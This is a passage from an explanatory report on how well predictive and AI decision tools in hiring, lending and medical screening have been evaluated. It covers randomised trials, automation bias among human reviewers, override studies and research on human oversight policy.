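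The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women also shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, though nobody had documented a deliberate change to the system. Shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved over the same period, which may account for part of the narrowing. The result of a single-year audit would therefore have depended heavily on the year chosen.

### Why employers have so little to check against

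Barcelona Activa could not have tested whether its shortlists contained the best workers, because any performance ratings stay with the employers. Even an employer that runs its own screening has few outcomes to study. It may hire one person from 400 applicants, and some hires leave before anyone rates them. Supervisors in different teams also rate people by different standards, and managers who override a screening test further affect which applicants are hired and rated.

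Selective labels can also make a good hiring test look useless. Suppose a company hires the top 10% of applicants by test score, and the correlation between score and job performance would be 0.40 if it hired everyone. Scores vary so little among the people it does hire that the correlation falls to about 0.18, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. The company would need about 250 hires in comparable jobs for an 80% chance of detecting any relationship, and with 50 hires it would probably miss it. Missing outcomes made the score look better than it was in the lending example because officers had used other information, but they make the test look worse here because the company selected people by their scores.

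Analysts can correct for this if they know how widely scores vary among all applicants and can assume that the same relationship holds for the people who were rejected. That assumption is hard to test for the same reason as in reject inference. So employers often check whether a system agrees with recruiters instead, but Zhao and Wei warn against automatically treating human agreement as the truth.

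### How far to believe a good result

Suppose vendors report an AUC of 0.85 for a credit score, a sepsis alert and a hiring tool. The credit result is the easiest to interpret because default has a date and a fixed definition, and a large lender sees thousands of cases. The lender can be fairly confident in the score for people like those it already approves, as long as the economy is stable. It should be much less confident about using the score to approve people it used to decline, but it can learn more by lending to a few of them at random.

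Medical records can be better than credit records for checking a score's accuracy when everyone gets the same follow-up whatever their score, but they are worse when the outcome depends on who ordered a test. Accuracy varies so much between hospitals that a result from one is mainly a reason to check the score at another. Hospitals have a practical advantage over lenders, because they can run an alert silently on all their patients before staff see it and still learn who fell ill.

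An AUC of 0.85 for a hiring tool deserves little confidence until the employer knows what the tool predicted. If it predicted whether a recruiter would invite someone, the figure shows that the tool imitates recruiters well, including any mistakes they made. If it predicted job performance, the employer should ask how many people the vendor followed, who rated them and whether the tool had already influenced who was hired.

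## What randomised trials in real workplaces and clinics found

Outcome records can show that a score predicts illness or default, but not that anyone is better off because an organisation uses it. An accurate sepsis alert saves nobody if nurses ignore it or would have noticed the same patients anyway. Researchers measure a tool's effect as staff actually use it by randomly assigning people to be handled with or without it and comparing the two groups' outcomes.

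Because chance decides who goes where, the groups are alike on average in everything except the tool, including things nobody recorded. If a share p₁ of the n₁ people in one group have the outcome, and a share p₀ of the n₀ people in the other, the estimated effect is p₁ − p₀, with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀).

The comparison has to include everyone assigned to either group, even people for whom the tool failed. If researchers dropped the applicants who hung up on an AI interviewer, the rest would no longer be comparable with the other group.

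### Job interviews by an AI voice agent

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) tested an AI voice agent as a job interviewer with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. The 2025 version of the paper describes the design in detail. Of the 70,884 applications the firm received between March and June 2025, 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to the AI agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

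The agent followed the recruiters' interview guide and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test, then decided whether to make an offer.

The 2026 version reports that applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to receive an offer. It also reports more job starts, better retention and no decline in the productivity of the people hired. The 2025 version gives the underlying figures, as shares of all applications in each group:

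| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The formula above gives a gap in offers of 1.0 percentage point, give or take about 0.6. A later abstract, in the Tinbergen Institute's *AI Automation of Job Interviews* (2025), reports a retention gain of 16–18% over periods of up to four months.

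The retention figures count everyone who applied, so they rise when more people start work, even if those people are no more likely to stay. The AI interviews led to more hires, but among people who started work, 82% in both groups were still employed after a month (626 of 763 with human interviewers and 2,172 of 2,653 with the AI).

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI agent drew out more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. But recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, while the agent did so in about 7%. The agent's interviews may have covered more topics simply because more applicants had the chance to continue.

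Leniency is another possible explanation for the additional hires, but it is unlikely to be the only one. Recruiters graded their own interviews in one group and the agent's in the other, and they gave the agent's interviews fewer low scores. If they had only lowered their standards, the additional hires should have been worse. But 56% of offers in the AI group led to a hire who was still employed a month later, compared with 53% in the human group, and productivity did not fall.

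The agent had technical problems in 7% of its interviews, and another 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI. The affected applicants stayed in the comparison, so the gains already account for those failures, but not for staff time. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

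The trial tested AI only as a way to gather information. Recruiters made every hiring decision, so the results don't support letting the agent reject anyone.

The setting also helped, because the firm had a steady supply of vacancies and its recruiters could make an offer to everyone above a certain standard. An employer with one vacancy and 400 applicants would make one offer however good the interviews were, so it could gain only by choosing a better person. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended. The firm supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

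When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who used these data to model what would happen if employers judged applicants partly by which interviewer they chose. In the model, weaker applicants ended up worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

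A second trial, *Better Together* (Aka and colleagues, 2025), randomised 36,862 applicants and found that an AI interview raised the pass rate in the final round by 20 percentage points. The comparison group had no interview at the earlier stage, so some of the gain may have come from adding an interview rather than from using AI.

### Recorded interviews scored by software

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, came closer to testing AI as a judge of applicants. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. They invited 2,535 to record answers to set questions with no interviewer present and told them whether AI or the hiring team would assess the recording. They offered 94 others a live video interview and asked the remaining 667 only to click a link to confirm their interest.

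Only 40% completed the recorded interview, compared with 68% for the live interview and 85% for the link. Among applicants with résumé scores in the top tenth, 92% clicked the link but only 44% completed the recorded interview. Women completed it about 5 percentage points less often than men.

AI does not seem to have been the main deterrent. Completion was only 3 points lower when applicants expected an AI assessment, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate survey experiment, people considered recorded interviews less fair than live ones and thought employers invited more applicants to the recorded ones. An employer that studied only the completed interviews would not notice which applicants it had lost.

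A commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters then separately scored 1,019 of the recorded interviews. The tool used only transcripts, and its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings and did not know that an AI was also scoring them. The tool's scores and the recruiters' scores correlated at 0.43. When all four recruiters scored the same 100 candidates, their scores correlated at 0.66, so they agreed with one another more than with the tool.

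The next table shows who would have been on a shortlist of the top quarter.

| | Everyone scored | Recruiters' shortlist | AI's shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Under-represented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

The recruiters' shortlist was closer to the make-up of the pool than the AI's. These shares imply that the recruiters would have shortlisted women at about 0.85 times the rate for men, while the AI would have shortlisted men at about 0.64 times the rate for women, well below the usual warning level of 0.80. The paper reports even larger differences for the top 10%, but so many candidates tied for the recruiters' highest scores that their "top 10%" included about a quarter of the pool.

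To find out whether the AI's or the recruiters' scores were better, Avery and colleagues looked up the candidates on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80% of them. They could follow candidates with low scores as well as high ones, which avoids much of the selective labels problem. A candidate whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores.

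Neither score predicted much about who found a new job or role. The AI's score explained about 2% of the variation, and the recruiters' score about 0.6%. When the researchers put both scores in one model, the difference between them was only borderline significant. Finding a new job is also a weak measure of how well someone works, since it depends on what other employers wanted, including any prejudices they had. The study included only four recruiters, so the result may not apply to others.

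The study compared scores, so it doesn't show what would happen if an employer hired from the AI's shortlist without human review. Jabarian and Henkel cite one study that came closer to testing this. In that 2020 paper, Cowgill examined AI that could override human hiring decisions and found effects on job acceptance and productivity.

### A risk score that decides how many radiologists look

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could show which scans need only one radiologist. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported reading, half to each, and excluded 19 from the analysis.

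The software gave each scan in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot possible cancers. This resembles the lender's review band described earlier, except that radiologists looked at every scan and made the final decision.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
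|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The reading workload fell by 44.2%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), which brings together all three published analyses of the trial. If every scan would otherwise have had exactly two readings, about 12% still got a second reader.

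Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were the main outcome because they show what screening missed. The trial tested for non-inferiority, which meant the AI-supported method would pass if the researchers could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with the standard method. The ratio of the AI-supported rate to the standard rate was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method narrowly passed. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. They are good evidence that saving so much reading time did not make screening much less safe, but they don't establish that interval cancers fell.

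The extra detections are harder to interpret. For every 1,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings (interval cancers). Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening. Some might never have caused harm, so the women were overdiagnosed and treated unnecessarily. The higher sensitivity doesn't show how many cancers were in each group. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, here 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), so finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one.

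*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes a favourable view because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding invasive cancers is more likely to bring a real benefit, since overdiagnosis is a particular worry with cancers that have not yet invaded nearby tissue. But some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

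The result should carry over best to programmes in which two radiologists already read every scan, because where only one does, there is no second reading to save. The result also comes from one country and one version of the software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared that version with version 2.1 on past scans. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. Under the trial's rule, more than half of those missed cancers would therefore have gone to a single reader.

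Other trials support AI that points out something a doctor can check. Sánchez describes two in colonoscopy. In one, with 685 patients, software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the other, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial measured later cancers. In a trial at four stroke centres, automatic alerts shortened the wait for clot removal by about 11 minutes, but the trial was not large enough to show whether patients recovered better.

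The clearest example of a system working alone is software that detects diabetic eye disease. In a study of 900 people with diabetes, it correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, and no specialist checked the images at the point of care. The study tested only accuracy and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether patients screened by the software kept more of their sight than they would have with ordinary care.

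### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where many patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and treat people but are not doctors. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officers' electronic notes to a language model, which checks for mistakes at points such as diagnosis and choice of treatment. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer credited the tool with catching a child's condition. The officer referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. The officer said that otherwise the child "would have just gone home".

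*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) found that clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when they had an AI decision-support tool. It was a quality-improvement study, and several of its authors worked for Penda.

The later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to use a tool based on GPT-4o and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

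Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, according to ReachMD, a medical news service. The difference was not statistically significant. Notes and treatment plans were better with the tool, and antibiotic costs were lower. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the tool safe based on these results.

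The patient result is less informative than the number of patients suggests. Treatment rarely failed in either group, and patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information than an independent patient would. The usual correction divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of patients per clinician, about 94 here, and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. Even if ρ were only 0.01, the 9,691 patients would be worth about 5,000 independent ones. With groups of equal size, the results would then be compatible with anything from about 0.6 percentage points fewer failures to 1.0 points more.

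If the tool reduced treatment failures by 16%, as it did diagnostic errors, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial would need roughly 55,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, before any correction for patients who share a clinician. The Kenyan trial therefore does not show whether fewer errors led to healthier patients. Many errors may also have no effect within 14 days, because most minor illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does.

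Clinicians kept full responsibility for their decisions, and patients did not see the tool. The researchers screened 17,626 patients and enrolled 55% of them, so the results may not apply to the rest. Officers in both groups worked in the same network of clinics, so the trial would understate the tool's effect if those without it learned from colleagues who had it.

The tool was built to catch errors in busy clinics, and doctors in a specialist hospital make different mistakes. Models much stronger than GPT-4o are now available and might catch more errors, but only another trial can show whether patients benefit.

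### Automated lending

There seems to be much less randomised evidence on automated loan approval. *Rise of the Machines*, by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, reports an experiment at a car-loan company. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned about 10% more than loans underwritten by people, and fewer of them defaulted. However, a comparison of loans cannot show whether the algorithm turned away more people who would have repaid.

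A trial can avoid part of this problem by comparing the total result for all applicants, counting each refusal as zero. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to its officers and 1,000 to an automated system. As before, it gains 1,000 on each repaid loan and loses 3,000 on each default.

| | Officers | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 700 |
| Defaulted | 30 (5%) | 42 (6%) |
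| Repaid | 570 | 658 |
| Total profit | 480,000 | 532,000 |

The system's loans default more often, but the system earns the lender more because it approves more people who repay. The lender can compare the two groups without knowing what would have happened to the applicants it refused, because the groups were alike to begin with. The trial still wouldn't measure the harm to reliable applicants who were refused, unless the lender followed them through their credit files.

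Lenders have several likely reasons for running or publishing few such trials. At the European banks described earlier, full automation is available mostly for small loans. Results take a year or two, and the lender bears the losses if the new method is worse. Lenders also have a commercial reason to keep a successful method to themselves. Treating similar applicants differently at random may be hard to explain to customers and regulators, although something similar already happens when an application reaches a strict officer instead of a lenient one by chance.

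Blattner and Nelson's natural experiment only partly fills the gap, because it shows what happens when banks lend more freely, not when software replaces a loan officer. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, which found that AI agents were less effective than people at debt collection calls. Software that does well in job interviews may therefore not do well in conversations about money.

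## Whether human reviewers catch the system's mistakes

In most of the trials described so far, a person made the final decision. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject no applicant without human review. Some laws also require human oversight. But a reviewer improves decisions only by overruling the system when it is wrong.

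### What a reviewer has to achieve

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right. A reviewer checks them all and overrides 130.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 810 | 60 |
| Reviewer overrides | 90 | 40 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Under-reliance is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides, here 90 of 900, or 10%.

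This reviewer has some skill, because they disagree four times as often when the system is wrong (40%) as when it is right (10%). Yet accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, since 40 overrides fixed a mistake and 90 created one. If the system's error rate is e, and the reviewer overrides a share c of its wrong recommendations and a share f of its right ones, accuracy changes by

e × c − (1 − e) × f.

A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if c / f is greater than (1 − e) / e, where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The ratio c / f must be above 1.5 for a system that is right 60% of the time, and above 9 for one that is right 90% of the time, so a more accurate system is harder for a reviewer to improve on. The break-even ratio also changes if some errors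 are worse than others, as they were for the lender that paid for second opinions.

The override rate alone is a poor measure of the quality of review. Someone who overrode 130 recommendations at random would end up with about 796 correct decisions, compared with this reviewer's 850, and someone who approved everything without reading it would end up with 900.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, which are acting on wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, which are failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist will make omission errors, because they never see the good applicants the system left out.

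### Résumé screeners with a biased assistant

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a biased recommendation. They recruited US adults online and analysed 1,526 screening tasks by 528 of them. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, and other people had rated their work histories as about equally good. Two of these four were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth résumé was a decoy, with experience from a different occupation.

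Participants did the first task without AI. In the others, they saw recommendations that the researchers had invented. Some were neutral, some were moderately biased at rates copied from three real language models, and some were severely biased, recommending both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other. Anyone who avoided the decoy had to choose more candidates from one group than from the other, and the table shows how often most of the chosen candidates were white.

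| AI's recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants did, jobs paying $110,000–135,000 | Participants did, jobs paying $30,000–35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
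| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's when the bias was moderate, and they went against the AI in only 9–15% of tasks when it was severe.

The experiment's design probably exaggerates how much people defer to the AI. The qualified candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing someone worse, and it was reasonable to use its advice to break a tie. Participants who accepted both severely biased recommendations had also determined which group would be in the majority before they made a third choice. The participants were not professional recruiters, and the researchers excluded the 15% of original tasks in which they picked the decoy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers leave a bias uncorrected, but weaker evidence that they would pass over a clearly better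 candidate.

Even an expert could not have spotted the moderate bias from a single shortlist. If a system favours white candidates 75% of the time, each recommendation may look sensible, and the pattern appears only across many of them. To detect this kind of bias, someone has to audit the system's decisions together instead of reviewing them one at a time.

Participants resisted more when the bias was easy to recognise. Among those who said the AI's recommendations had not been important to them, choices moved by only 4 percentage points on average when severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, with white men recommended for well-paid jobs and other men for badly paid ones, but by 49 points when equally severe bias ran against the stereotype.

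Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates instead of afterwards. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily people link a racial group with high or low status. For well-paid jobs, taking it first raised the preference for Black or Hispanic candidates by about 13 points. But no single comparison was statistically significant, and the effect did not clearly depend on what the AI had recommended. The test may have made people think about stereotypes without making them more critical of the AI.

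### Doctors given wrong advice

In medicine, researchers can test reviewers by giving them advice that is plainly wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced caught more of the mistakes, but they still rated only 46% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right.

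*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar trial with a language model. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers offered half of them unaltered advice and the other half advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

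Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 20. If the whole difference came from the three cases with altered advice, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

Neither experiment included doctors who worked without advice. Some of the gap may therefore reflect help the misled doctors didn't get, rather than harm from the errors. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly increased accuracy, but wrong advice reduced it below its level without AI.

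The planted error rates, 30% and 50%, were also higher than a hospital would knowingly accept. Rarer errors would do less total harm, but reviewers might catch a smaller share of them, because a long run of good advice gives people little reason to keep checking.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases for specialists. The researchers could not reliably tell from the specialists' notes which of them had the chatbot's help. They take this as compelling evidence that the doctors were not copying its content. But it doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed a serious mistake.

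### Good advice that doctors misuse

Reviewers can also lose accuracy by using good advice poorly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated why this happens. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists worked with or without the AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the averaged judgment of five senior specialists.

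The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's estimate with a radiologist's reached 0.88, so each estimate contained information that the other lacked. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history made their estimates more accurate on average. Showing them the AI's probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve average accuracy.

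The average combined gains and losses. The AI's estimate helped radiologists when it confidently ruled out an abnormality, and hurt when it fell in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but hurt those who had been confident, and usually right, that there was no abnormality.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose one patient in five has a condition, so the odds are 1 to 4. A shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in patients who have it, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI detects the same shadow and also estimates 50%. If it has found nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again, which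 raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%.

The researchers show that if radiologists only underweighted the AI's estimate, they would still do better with it than without it. Only the double counting can make good information harmful. The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should assign most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's estimate.

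That conclusion depends on using expert opinion as the standard, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. The radiologists had also seen only 50 practice examples of the AI's output. Radiologists who used the same tool for years and learned how their patients fared might combine the information better.

### When managers and lenders overrule a score

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) used employment records from 15 firms to study what happens when managers can overrule a score in their ordinary work. The firms hired for low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry or call-centre work, and had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. The firms' main problem was turnover, as the median worker left after 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%.

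The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant with a lower colour over one with a higher colour. They divided this count by the largest number possible in that pool to get the exception rate. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each has passed over two greens for one yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is one-third. The average rate in the data was 22%.

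A manager might make exceptions because an interview revealed something that the test missed, or because of prejudice or overconfidence. Hoffman and colleagues reasoned that if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful that the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should hire better workers. But among managers at the same location, those with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. Where the researchers could measure output per hour, they found no sign that these workers compensated by being more productive.

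The comparison was not randomised. The records did not include job offers, so a manager whose green-rated applicants had all declined offers would appear to have overruled the test. A workplace that put off good applicants might also lose its staff faster. The study compared managers who overruled the test often with those who did so less often, so it cannot show that banning the practice would have been best.

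*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 lenders, all businesses that let other businesses buy now and pay later. A credit platform gave the lenders a machine-generated risk score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. Half the lenders, chosen at random, also got a slider to raise or lower the limit based on their own expertise and information.

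Customers of the lenders with the slider later had better payment records and credit scores on average. The improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with no public accounts or social media presence, and the slider made no clear difference for other customers. Where lenders were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but also won more future orders. The experiment was too short to show whether the extra sales were worth the extra risk in the long run.

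The results of the two studies could both be true in the same firm. Costello and colleagues measured the average effect of allowing more discretion, while Hoffman and colleagues compared people who already had it. Discretion could help on average even if the people who use it most do worst.

The reviewers also had different information and incentives. A supplier may have dealt with a customer for years and know things that aren't in any database, whereas a recruiter has a résumé and a short interview. The suppliers bore the loss when a customer failed to pay. The recruiters probably didn't manage the people they hired, so a quick departure hurt them less than it hurt the firm.

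Research at a small-business lender in China supports this explanation. The lender relied on staff alone until 2020, then on AI alone, and since mid-2023 on loan officers who see the AI's recommendation, according to a presentation of the work, *The value of Man in AI and Man*. The paper, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), found that officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations would have earned when they used more "soft" information, such as impressions of the owner, and less when their own interests diverged from the lender's. In the car-loan experiment described earlier, *Rise of the Machines*, human underwriters matched the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on complex and risky ones. The gap was widest where their interests were most likely to conflict with the company's.

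### Whether a pair beats its better member

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In 2026 they repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using almost entirely different studies. Effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the pair did better.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the analysis | 106 experiments | 420 papers |
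| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average, a person working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. An employer who compares recruiters with and without a tool may therefore see a real improvement but miss that the tool alone would have done better.

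The second comparison is slightly unfair to pairs. Researchers pick the better member after seeing the results, so a lucky score raises the standard the pair has to meet. This comparison also draws on less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the 2026 analysis come from tests that also measured AI alone.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found losses in decision tasks, gains in creating content, and no clear overall effect in studies from 2022–23. The 2026 figure does not support one possible reading of the 2022–23 result, that newer systems were closing the gap.

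Results also depend on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, pairs did better than the stronger partner alone by 0.46 when the person was stronger, and worse by 0.54 when the AI was. Perhaps people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is bad. The 2026 analysis did not find such a large gain when the person was stronger, so the 2024 gain is less certain than it looked.

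Human-AI pairs did better in studies that divided the work between them, for example by giving each a different part of the task. That fits the radiology experiment's advice to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat such patterns as hypotheses, because those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways. The review also relied on AI agents to find the studies and extract the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

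### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who depends on a system may gradually lose the ability to notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy but still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the introduction, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of patients examined without AI (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points, give or take about 4.5. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

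If the software caused the drop, the harm extends to every patient these doctors examine without it. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have examined patients less carefully, and the additional patients may have been healthier.

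Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted examinations, which is below the rate before the software arrived, even though randomised trials have found that such software raises detection. The difference could be due to chance, or something unrelated to skill may have lowered detection in all examinations, with or without the software.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Doctors used to on-screen prompts may instead have searched less actively without them, which would harm patients just as much but might be easier to reverse. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then testing everyone on the same recorded examinations. Trainees need a separate study because someone who has only reviewed a system's output may never acquire the skill.

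### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Green also argues that the policies make it easier for an agency to adopt a system that nobody has shown to be sound, since the agency can answer any objection by pointing to the person who checks the system's output. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

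Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

The experiments with résumés and mammograms support the claim about people's abilities. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by members of the résumé study's team, likewise argues that current rules on human review fall short. Wilson and colleagues still want to keep people in these decisions, because people can be flexible, can be held accountable, and have a moral capacity that software lacks.

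One argument for human oversight is that it has purposes besides accuracy. The computer scientist Reuben Binns has argued that human judgment can serve individual justice, which means assessing people on their own circumstances and not only as members of a statistical group. For example, an applicant with an unusual but innocent explanation for something in their file needs a reviewer who can consider it and change the decision. This is a good argument for allowing appeals, but a weaker one for having staff skim every recommendation.

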